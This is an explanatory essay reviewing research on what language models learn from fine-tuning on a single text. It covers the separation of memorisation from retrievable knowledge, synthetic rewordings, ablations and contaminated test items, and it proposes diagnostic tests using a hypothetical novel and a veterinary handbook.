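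A tester can check whether a task depends on a text by putting the text in the original model's prompt. If the model scores no higher that way, storing the text in its weights is unlikely to help. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports this check for questions about films from 2023. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 9.5% correctly without the film's Wikipedia article and 72.2% with it. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) reports the same check for questions from QuALITY, which are about articles and short books. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 86.1%. Both sets of questions clearly depend on the texts, so the weak results that both groups later got from training on those texts can't be due to the texts being irrelevant.

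The check covers only the information in a text. Training on a novel could also improve a skill, such as keeping track of who is speaking, and only comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on the 500 questions would show that.

### The model stores the text, but a question does not retrieve it

A model trained on novel A might complete "sold the boat to a man named" with "Orrin" but fail to answer "Who bought the keeper's boat?", because it has associated the name with that exact wording rather than with the boat.

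Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, found signs that BART, an early language model, could retain passages but still fail to answer questions about them. They trained it on 547 Wikipedia passages, then blanked out the answers to a set of questions in those passages and had the model restore them. It restored 66.3% correctly, up from 3.6% before training. They then took models that could restore most of the answers and fine-tuned them to answer questions about the same passages, but the models still failed most of the test questions. This fine-tuning also made them worse at restoring the passages, so some failures may have come from lost knowledge.

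Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed an experiment that could separate the two causes. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models with the same questions about the other half, for whom the training data had included only biographies.

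When each person had only one biography, the models predicted the first token of each biographical detail with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, they answered those questions almost perfectly. But they correctly answered almost none of the questions about the other people, even when a 682-million-parameter model had trained on each biography 1,350 times. They did better on birth dates, with 33% correct, probably because the date always came directly after the person's name.

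Forgetting does not explain this result. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which leave most of the original weights unchanged, and accuracy improved only slightly. Rewording the biographies made a much larger difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
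| Five, worded differently but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded differently and with shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal activations as it read a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time before the word preceding the employer's name, but almost 100% of the time at that word. The model had stored something like "the person born on this date, who went to this university, works at Meta", and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those details. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as it had read the name.

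Even with a single biography per person, accuracy reached 86.6% on questions about half of the people when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed all the biographies with questions about the other half from the start of training. So the order of training matters as well as the wording. A model that has already practised answering questions from memory may store new text in a more accessible form.

### A pretrained model does better, but not by much

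These models had trained only on biographies. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2, which had ordinary pretraining, would have the same difficulty. They trained it on the opening sections of 256 film articles until its perplexity on them fell to 1, the lowest possible value. They then asked about five questions per article and counted only exact matches as correct.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
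|---|---|---|
| Before training, without the article | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After training on the articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| After also training on questions about other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Before training, with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse". The smaller Llama 2 model gained about a third of what it would have gained from having the article in the prompt, and the larger one just under half. Unlike the models trained only on biographies, Llama 2 could use some of what it had stored. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its varied pretraining had already taught it to answer questions from memory. Llama 2's accuracy kept rising as its perplexity on the articles fell, so memorising more of the text helped it answer questions about that text.

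"Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners" attributes part of the remaining difficulty to how documents present facts. The article on *Oppenheimer* says that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's title. To answer who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have connected that sentence with a title that appeared much earlier. Novels often present facts this way too. A chapter may call Orrin "he" for several pages, and a reader may need an earlier chapter to know whose boat he is rowing.

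Changing the order of training also helped. In the most successful version, the models trained first on questions about other films, then on those questions together with their articles, and finally on the test articles. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.4% to 62.7%, although the test articles were the same.

A simple test for model A is to ask it to write out the relevant scene before answering. If it can't say who bought the boat when asked directly, but gives the right name after reciting the scene, it had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the question alone. Wang and colleagues found that BART answered more accurately when it also produced the related passage. This test works only for scenes the model can recite. For the rest of the novel, the tester could fine-tune another copy of the original model on several rewordings of each chapter, using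 the same total number of tokens. If that copy answers more questions correctly, the original wording was part of the problem. Wording may also partly explain why models memorised FictionalQA's outlines with little gain in accuracy.

### Explanations help more than paraphrases

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, looked at what kind of rewording works best. They chose 36 documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data. For each document, a language model wrote nine paraphrases and three auxiliary views, which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained base models on different combinations of these texts, mixed with ordinary web text, and gave every combination the same number of tokens about the documents.

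They scored the models on facts stated in the documents and on inferences from one or more of those facts. For each type, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer at the end of a sentence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps under conditions close to its original pretraining.

| Training text | Facts: log-probability | Facts: accuracy | Inferences: log-probability | Inferences: accuracy |
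|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Training on the original documents made the factual answers about 540 times as probable (geometric mean) but raised accuracy on factual questions by only 2.9 points. Training on the auxiliary views alone made the same answers about 75 times as probable but raised accuracy by 8 points. Ranking the trained models only by the log-probability of facts would have put the most accurate one last. This is partly because the sentences in the log-probability test closely follow the wording of the documents, which favours a model trained on that wording.

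The accuracy gains are modest, and there were only 322 multiple-choice questions about inferences. Related models wrote both the auxiliary views and the questions, which might have given the views an unfair advantage. Lee and colleagues checked for this and found the exact answers less often in the views than in the original documents. The strength of the model that wrote the views made little difference. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 38.5% to 40.5% across eleven ways of generating the views, compared with 37.7% for the originals and paraphrases.

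Paraphrases barely helped in this table, which seems to contradict the biography experiment. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit depends on batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each update to its weights. Paraphrases helped with small batches, where the documents made up more of the training text, but the benefit faded with large ones. People who fine-tune a model on one book usually use small batches, so paraphrases may still help them.

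### Knowledge that a model can build on

The biography experiment linked whether a model could access a detail about a person to whether a linear classifier could read that detail from the person's name. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested a related idea in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, using facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining. They distinguish active facts, which a model can use to learn something new, from inert facts, which it can recall but can't build on in a given task.

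Their method starts with a relation the model has already learned, such as the continent of each city or country, and replaces each answer with an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tune the model on the labels for some places, presenting them as facts about an invented novel without explaining the rule, and then test it on the other places. After training on "Paris, crab", a model that can build on what it learned about continents should also give "crab" for Munich.

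Every model learned the labels in its training data perfectly, but accuracy on the remaining subjects varied widely between relations. Before fine-tuning the models, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answers, such as the continents, from each model's activations. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with accuracy on the remaining subjects at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the eleven models. How well the model could recall the original facts correlated less strongly with that accuracy, at between 0.63 and 0.74. The classifier measure remained a strong predictor after they controlled for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

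The models' mistakes fit the same pattern. A model that labelled Munich "zebra" had in effect placed Munich in Asia. These implied answers matched one of the classifier's top three choices in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors between subjects. They matched one of the three answers the model itself ranked highest before fine-tuning in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

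The results are correlations, because Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation more linear and then check whether it became easier to build on. They also studied facts from pretraining, not facts that a model had just learned from a book. If the pattern extends to new facts, two models that recite novel A equally well could differ in how well they learn more about its characters. A tester with access to the activations could train a classifier to predict, say, each character's home town from the model's activations on the character's name. But training and testing the classifier would take dozens of characters with recorded home towns, and few novels have that many.

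### The model already knew the answers

If the book is famous, the model may already have learned the plot in pretraining. Fine-tuning might then make passages extractable again, perhaps by substantially changing only a small share of the weights, without changing the model's answers to questions about the plot. The model can't have learned the plot of novel A in pretraining, because the novel is unpublished.

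A milder version of this problem occurs whenever a test leaves little room for improvement. The realistic upper limit is usually the model's score with the text in its prompt, rather than 100%. The smaller Llama 2 therefore had about 63 points to gain on the film questions. On the QuALITY questions, Yang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 39.5% without the texts and 60.4% when a search program put relevant extracts in the prompt, which left only about 21 points. Guessing among the four options would give 25% by itself. The rest of the 39.5% could come from earlier knowledge of the texts or from clues in the options, and either would reduce the room for improvement.

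Models that know more beforehand also tend to gain less. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 models on synthetic textbooks covering the background knowledge needed to understand the study's documents. Accuracy on questions about this background rose from 43.8% to 54.5% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 68.6% to 72.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have gained less because it already knew much of the material, though the models differ in other ways too.

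The tester can look separately at the questions that the original model got wrong. A model will get some of these right by chance on a second attempt, so accuracy on them will rise even if the model has learned nothing. The reference model should therefore answer the same questions. If the model trained on the book improves more on them than the reference model does, it has learned something that the overall score did not show.

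### Training on a narrow text does damage

A model could learn from a book but become worse at reasoning or following prompts. If it gains ten correct answers from what it learned about the book and loses ten because of these weaker skills, its total score stays the same.

Yang and colleagues found a case where the losses seem to have outweighed any gains. They continued pretraining the Llama 3 base model on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, about 1.3 million tokens in all. The model then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts without seeing the texts in the prompt. Its accuracy fell below the 39.5% it had scored before the continued pretraining, even though they had chosen the number of passes and the share of general web text by testing on a separate set of questions. The best combination was four passes with about 10% general text.

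Yang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The texts are much narrower than Llama 3's pretraining data, so heavy training on them may have harmed the model's general command of English. The texts also state each fact in only a few ways, which would make it hard to retrieve. The second reason can explain why the model failed to improve, but not why it got worse, because a model that had learned nothing usable should have stayed at 39.5%. Some damage therefore seems likely, though it may only have affected how well the model followed the test's instructions. They also didn't measure whether the model could recite the texts, so this result doesn't show how much it retained.

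Yang and colleagues did much better with synthetic text. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a text, then write about how pairs and groups of three are related. For novel A, one piece might be about Orrin and the boat, and another about Orrin, the boat and the keeper's daughter. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Two passes of training on this text, again with some general web text mixed in, raised the model's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%, which is 80% of the gain from putting relevant extracts in the prompt. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Repeatedly paraphrasing the texts improved accuracy much more slowly, and they stopped that experiment at 38 million tokens.

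It may seem odd that rewriting a text could help when it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a novel states that the keeper's daughter sold the boat to Orrin, and much later that Orrin sailed the boat to an island. In their model, training on the novel stores each stated link but not the link between the daughter and the island. Each synthetic text picks two items, looks for a chain of stated links between them and adds the missing links. Accuracy after t synthetic texts is then approximately

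Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share of possible links that the source states directly, C is the most that synthetic text can add, aₖ is the chance that one synthetic text fills in a link of type k, and μ(k) is the share of links of that type. Links that can be filled in through many different pairs appear early, and the rest take much longer, so growth slows down. Accuracy levels off once the texts have covered everything that follows from the source. The formula closely fits the measured scores, although a formula with several adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves.

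GPT-4 may have added knowledge of its own to the synthetic text, so Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, instead generated 334 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about the same size as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text but still rose steadily, and it ended above GPT-4's own score without the texts. Only 0.24% of the synthetic text's eight-token sequences appeared in the source, and almost none of its sixteen-token sequences did. The model therefore learned to answer questions about the texts with hardly any opportunity to memorise their sentences.

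Other experiments found that narrow training harmed models. As Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the film articles, its accuracy on an older set of general-knowledge questions declined. When Lee and colleagues trained a model in small batches on the original documents alone, its scores on inferences improved for about 20 exposures and then fell sharply. When they included paraphrases, the scores kept improving until about 40 exposures. Larger batches, which contained more general text, largely prevented the fall.

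Mixing in general text is therefore a good way to test whether fine-tuning damaged the model. The tester fine-tunes a second copy of the original model with the same number of passes through the novel, but adds general text to every batch. If general benchmark scores and answers about the novel both improve, the first training run had probably damaged the model. If only the benchmark scores improve, something else is preventing the model from using what it learned about the novel.

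### The answer format hides what the model learned

A fine-tuned model might respond to "Who bought the keeper's boat?" with a page of prose in which Orrin, the buyer, rows away from the harbour. A scoring program that accepts only one-word answers would mark this response wrong, even though it contains the right name.

Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when Llama 2 stopped following the question-and-answer format after several passes through the film articles. They solved it by including 64 question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Yang had similar trouble with online-course questions, which varied in their number of options and sometimes had more than one right answer. Models trained on only a few million synthetic tokens often failed to follow the examples in the prompt, so the scoring program couldn't parse their answers.

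Answer format probably explains little of the gap that remained in the film experiment. Jiang and colleagues scored answers both by exact match and by a looser measure that allows for longer answers and small differences in wording. After training on the articles, the smaller model scored 27.6% on exact matches and 31.6% on the looser measure. With the article in the prompt, it scored 72.2% and 75.4%. The gap was therefore almost the same on both measures, at 44.6 and 43.8 points.

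To test this explanation, the tester can have a person mark a sample of the responses, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. The tester can also fine-tune again with a few dozen questions and answers unrelated to the book. The model can't learn who bought the boat from these, so if the score rises, it had probably learned the answer already. Adding the same questions to the reference model's training data would show any general improvement in answering.

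### Whether the results apply to instruction-tuned models

Most of these experiments used base models or models trained from scratch. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained to answer questions, and the biography and film experiments both suggest that such training makes new text easier to use. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including several varied biographies of some people raised accuracy on questions about people with only one. An instruction-tuned model has trained on varied accounts of many people and events, so it may store a new novel in a more accessible form than their models could.

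The closest test is a version of the film experiment in which Llama 2 trained first on questions about other films and then on the test articles. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6%, compared with 27.6% after training on the articles alone. The 70-billion-parameter model improved more, from 41.7% to 49.7%, but was still far below the 78.2% it scored with the article in the prompt. Training on short questions about films is much narrower than full instruction tuning, so a real chat model could do better or worse.

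Yang and colleagues used the opposite order, training their models on the QuALITY texts before instruction-tuning them. They then asked the models to summarise the texts given only the title and author. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts added false claims but hardly any more of the main points. The model trained on synthetic text added more of the main points with only a small increase in false claims. Instruction tuning therefore did not fix the problem with training on the original texts.

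Mehri and Schütze tested both base and post-trained models and found a similarly strong link between linear knowledge and later learning, with a correlation of 0.87 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 for the post-trained version. Lee and colleagues used only base models, so it is less certain that auxiliary views help an instruction-tuned model as much. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that format is a greater risk for chat models, because fine-tuning can disrupt the way they normally respond. A chat model fine-tuned on a novel will probably also be worse at answering questions about the text than at reciting it, but these experiments don't establish how much worse.

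### Deciding between the explanations

The tester can start by reading the responses, checking the original model's scores and putting the text in the prompt, since these tests take the least compute and need no further training. A result that fits one explanation doesn't rule out the others. For example, a model might answer in the wrong format and also be unable to retrieve half of the facts.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Deciding test |
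|---|---|---|
| The task does not use the book | The model answers more questions about the book, but no more questions about other books. | Put the relevant text in the original model's prompt. The task score should not rise. |
| The model stores the text, but a question does not retrieve it | The model completes the book's sentences but can't answer questions about the same facts. | Have the model recite the scene before answering, or train a copy on reworded chapters. Accuracy should rise. |
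| The model already knew the answers | The original model scores close to what it gets with the text in the prompt. | Score only the questions that the original model got wrong. Any gain over the reference model should appear there. |
| Narrow training does damage | Scores fall on general benchmarks and on questions with the passage in the prompt. | Train again with general text mixed in and the same number of passes through the book. Both kinds of score should recover. |
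| The answer format hides what the model learned | Many responses are unreadable, very long or very short, but contain the right answer. | Mark the same responses by hand, or compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Accuracy should rise. |

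## When the task score does rise

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on a veterinary handbook, and the model's score on a set of test cases rises from 60% to 70%. The model may have become better at diagnosis. It may instead have learned facts from the handbook, such as which drug treats a condition, or a way of phrasing answers that scores better. Or it may have memorised the answers to test cases that appear in the handbook.

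These explanations predict different results on further tests. Better diagnostic skill should carry over to cases the handbook doesn't discuss. New facts should help only with questions that depend on them. A change of style should appear in answers on any subject. Memorised answers should help only with cases the model trained on.

### Better imitations of an author

Fine-tuning on an author's books can greatly improve a model's imitation of that author. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers, most of them from leading American creative-writing programmes. They asked the writers and three chat models to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. Writers and models got the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and an outline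 of a real passage to recreate.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage the model would have to recreate. They cut the books into excerpts and trained each model to write each excerpt from a description of its content.

The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, when shown the author's original, the passage closer to it in style.

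Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that the reader chose the human one. Readers had to choose one passage from each pair, so the odds ratio is the square of the odds for the AI passage. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds for it are 74/26, or 2.85, and the odds ratio is about 8.1. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means readers chose the AI passage about three times in four, not eight times in nine. The table gives the odds ratios, with the AI's approximate share of choices in brackets.

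| | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, judging style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Writers, judging quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, judging style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, judging quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model on both questions. The writers' preference on quality was the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02.

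Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o no longer writing like a chatbot. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompting alone but only one of the 30 from fine-tuned models. The researchers had no matched baseline, such as a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a different author, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from learning a particular author's style. Training on any good literary prose might have improved quality as much.

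The size of the gain was almost unrelated to the amount of training text (correlation below 0.1). Tony Tulathimutte had written only two books, while the Murakami model trained on 22. This suggests that a model can learn to imitate a style from a small amount of text, but the evidence is limited. Training made one pass over the works of Murakami and three other authors and three passes over everyone else's, so the length of training varied less than the amount of text. Each author's result also depends on a single AI passage, which readers compared with three human ones.

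### The follow-up study

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62.2% afterwards. The study used the same 28 writers, 50 authors and design as the earlier one, this time with 131 general readers, so it is not an independent replication.

The percentages look more decisive than the earlier ones partly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted majority votes. In the first study, writers chose the human passage about 73% of the time when the models had only a prompt. If three such writers voted independently, a majority would choose the human passage about 83% of the time, so the two results agree.

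The follow-up is more useful for the reasons readers gave. Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and how a character's thoughts come through, while general readers more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One general reader objected to the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. In interviews after the study, one expert admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". A higher quality score may therefore mean that the model's writing became easier to read, or that it became better in the ways a novelist cares about.

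### Whether clean outputs rule out retention

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models' passages as non-verbatim. They compared each passage with the original it was meant to recreate, using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, where 1 means the texts are identical.

Their supplement also compares the passages with each author's complete works, and 25 of the 30 share phrases with them. The shared phrases make up 10.2% of the words in the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation. The Colson Whitehead imitation shares 30 words in two phrases, so at least one phrase is 15 words or longer, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some of the shared wording may have come from the outline in the prompt.

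Even if the passages had shared nothing with the books, this would not show that the models had retained nothing. The researchers discarded any output that reproduced some of the author's text and sampled again. If a model copied in one output out of ten, this would remove every copy. The prompts also asked for passages that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning data, so they were a poor test of whether a model could recite what it trained on.

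Liu and colleagues trained models in a similar way and found long verbatim runs among 100 samples per excerpt, but their models had memorised those books in pretraining. To find out what the 30 author models retained from fine-tuning, a tester would have to give each model the openings of passages from the books it was fine-tuned on, then either measure extraction probability or draw many samples and keep them all.

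### Removing part of the book

When a book improves a score, the tester can find out which part of the book was responsible by removing one part and repeating the test, which is called an ablation. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, did this with a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a recently documented language that was not in the models' training data. Earlier work had found that a chat model could translate Kalamang with the grammar in its prompt, apparently because it had learned from the linguist's explanations.

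Aycock and colleagues divided the book into two parts. One contained the example sentences and words with their English translations, and the other contained the explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book or one of the parts, then had it translate 100 test sentences. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words they shared with the correct ones.

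| Text in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None of the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Removing the explanations lowered the score by 3.6 points in one direction and slightly raised it in the other. Removing the examples lowered it by 11.8 and 6.9 points in the two directions. The 3.6-point loss shrank to 0.7 when the researchers set out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss of each. Across all the prompts they tried, the score closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

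The table also shows why a tester should try each part both alone and in combination. The explanations alone raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 11.6 points, but they added little once the model had the examples, presumably because both parts contain many of the same Kalamang words. A tester who tried only the explanations would have overestimated how much they contribute to the effect of the whole book.

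Because the book was in the prompt, these results don't show what a model would learn from training on each part. Aycock and colleagues did fine-tune a small translation model on the example sentences. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. When they fine-tuned Gemini on the same sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than with the sentences in its prompt. They suspect Gemini's extensive instruction tuning was the reason. They did not train a model on the explanations alone, so the fine-tuning ablation is incomplete.

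The developer with the veterinary handbook could fine-tune one copy of the model on the explanations, another on the practice cases and a third on both. Removing part of a book also shortens the training, and explanations make up about four-fifths of the Kalamang book. To make the comparison fair, the developer could train each copy on the same number of tokens, or add a copy trained on the handbook with an equal amount of text removed at random.

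An ablation's result also applies only to the task tested. Short summaries of Kalamang's grammatical features gave mixed results in translation, but when Aycock and colleagues added them to the examples, Gemini became slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

### What different training data teaches

Developers often say that fine-tuning teaches style well and facts badly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) began *From Style to Facts* with two experiments that seem to confirm this. In the first, they fine-tuned copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. Another model then matched responses to tones with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random matching. In the second, they fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its training data ended. It answered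 only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

But the two experiments differ in several ways besides style versus facts. A tone contains very little information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on conversations, whereas the other model was trained on articles and tested with questions.

*From Style to Facts* varied these factors separately in its main experiments, using nearly 700 fine-tuned models. It taught the models between 20 and 4,000 invented facts, with about the same amount of training text per fact. It kept only test items that a model could answer on all five attempts when its prompt contained the information.

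Training on question-and-answer pairs worked much better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. This is consistent with the gains from synthetic rewordings of a text, and suggests that a book's running prose is a poor format for teaching facts. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually gave a wrong number of about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew, even though the training text grew in proportion.

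It made little difference whether a fact was about the model's own persona or the outside world. Style may therefore be easier to teach mainly because it contains less information and developers usually teach it with examples that resemble the test.

The models were much worse at reasoning with the new facts than at answering direct questions about them. Training on worked reasoning problems raised scores on reasoning tests but lowered them on direct questions. A veterinary model might learn which drug treats a condition but get the dose wrong, and fail to use either fact in a complicated case. A tester who suspects that a gain comes from new facts should therefore ask about them in several formats and score numerical answers separately.

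The tester can check whether the gain came from facts or skill by putting the relevant page of the handbook, without any test answers, in the prompts of both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the original model then scores as well as the fine-tuned one, the gain probably came from information in the book. If the fine-tuned model still scores higher, it may have become better at using the information, although the tester must also rule out a change in how it formats answers.

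### When the book contains the answers

Textbooks contain exercises, and exam guides reprint past exam questions. If a test uses the same questions, a model fine-tuned on the book can score higher by remembering the answers. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which small models trained on test questions outscored larger ones.

Xu and colleagues' own results seem to suggest the opposite. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on the multiple-choice test MMLU and counted a question as memorised if a model, given the question, could reproduce all its answer options exactly. Depending on the model, 909 to 982 of the 14,006 questions counted as memorised. Accuracy on these questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest. They conclude that the models had learned some questions by rote without understanding them.

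A model that can recite a question's four options may still choose the wrong one, so this kind of memorisation plausibly gives little help. But the evidence that memorised questions have lower accuracy is weak. One MMLU subject, moral scenarios, has 895 questions that all use the same four options, which a model can copy from the examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues say they removed questions with repeated options, but the full test has only 14,042 questions, so if their total of 14,006 is right, nearly all of the 895 must still be included. These questions could account for most of the seemingly memorised ones, and the low accuracy might only mean that the models were bad at this subject.

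Xu and colleagues also developed a way to reword questions to remove phrasing that might trigger a remembered answer. A language model reduces each question to its subject, the property it asks for and any necessary context, and keeps the original answer options. To check that the rewording preserved the content, they gave GPT-4o both versions. Of the questions it got right in at least one version, it got 90.4% right in both, 5.1% only in the original and 4.5% only in the reworded version. The rewording therefore left the overall difficulty about the same. However, only about a third of the test questions passed the researchers' quality checks.

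They then scored smaller models on how well they had memorised each question and how much probability they assigned to the right answer in the reworded version. They classed about a fifth of the questions as learned by rote (the paper gives both 19.6% and 20.5%). They report a strong negative correlation between memorisation and ability. But they calculated it using only questions that were high on one measure and low on the other, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated.

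### Splitting the score

The simplest test for remembered answers is to search the book for the test items and score those items separately. Suppose the handbook contains 100 of the 400 veterinary test cases, along with their answers. For each of these 100, the tester also writes one version that describes the same case in different words and another that changes a detail so that the correct answer changes. For example, if the handbook prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, changing the dog's weight from 20 to 30 kilograms changes the correct dose from 100 to 150 milligrams.

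| Cases (invented figures) | Original model | After fine-tuning on the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cases not in the handbook | 180 right (60%) | 186 right (62%) |
| 100 cases in the handbook | 60 right | 95 right |
| The same 100, reworded | 60 right | 88 right |
| The same 100, with a changed answer | 59 right | 61 right |

On the original 400 cases, the score rose from 240 to 281 correct answers (60% to 70%). Of the 41 extra correct answers, 35 were on cases in the handbook. The other six were on the 300 cases not in the handbook, a gain of two percentage points that could easily be chance.

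The gain almost disappears when the cases are changed so that the handbook's answer is no longer correct, which shows that the model had not learned to diagnose them. Rewording alone would not have revealed this, because it removed only a small part of the gain. If, for example, 30 of the model's 39 wrong answers on the changed cases were the ones printed in the handbook, that would be strong evidence that it recognised the cases and gave the answers it remembered. If the model had learned how to calculate a dose, it should also have improved on the changed cases and on new ones that need the same calculation.

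The cases in the handbook might be easier than the others, so the tester should compare how much each group improved, not just the scores after training. Here the original model got 60% of both groups right. A search can also miss a case that the handbook words differently, which would inflate the measured gain on the supposedly new cases.

Cases that a vet writes after the model is trained can't be in the handbook or the pretraining data. They may be harder or easier than the old cases, so the original model needs to answer them too. A vet who writes them with the handbook open may produce close copies of its cases.

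If the developer hasn't trained the model yet, the best method is to first remove a random half of the practice cases, with their answers, from the handbook. Any gain on the removed cases can't come from remembering their answers in the handbook. If the model improves more on the cases left in, the difference is an estimate of how much it gained from training on those particular cases. The developer could also train another copy on a handbook with all the cases but none of the answers. If that copy improves just as much on the printed cases, the printed answers didn't cause the gain.
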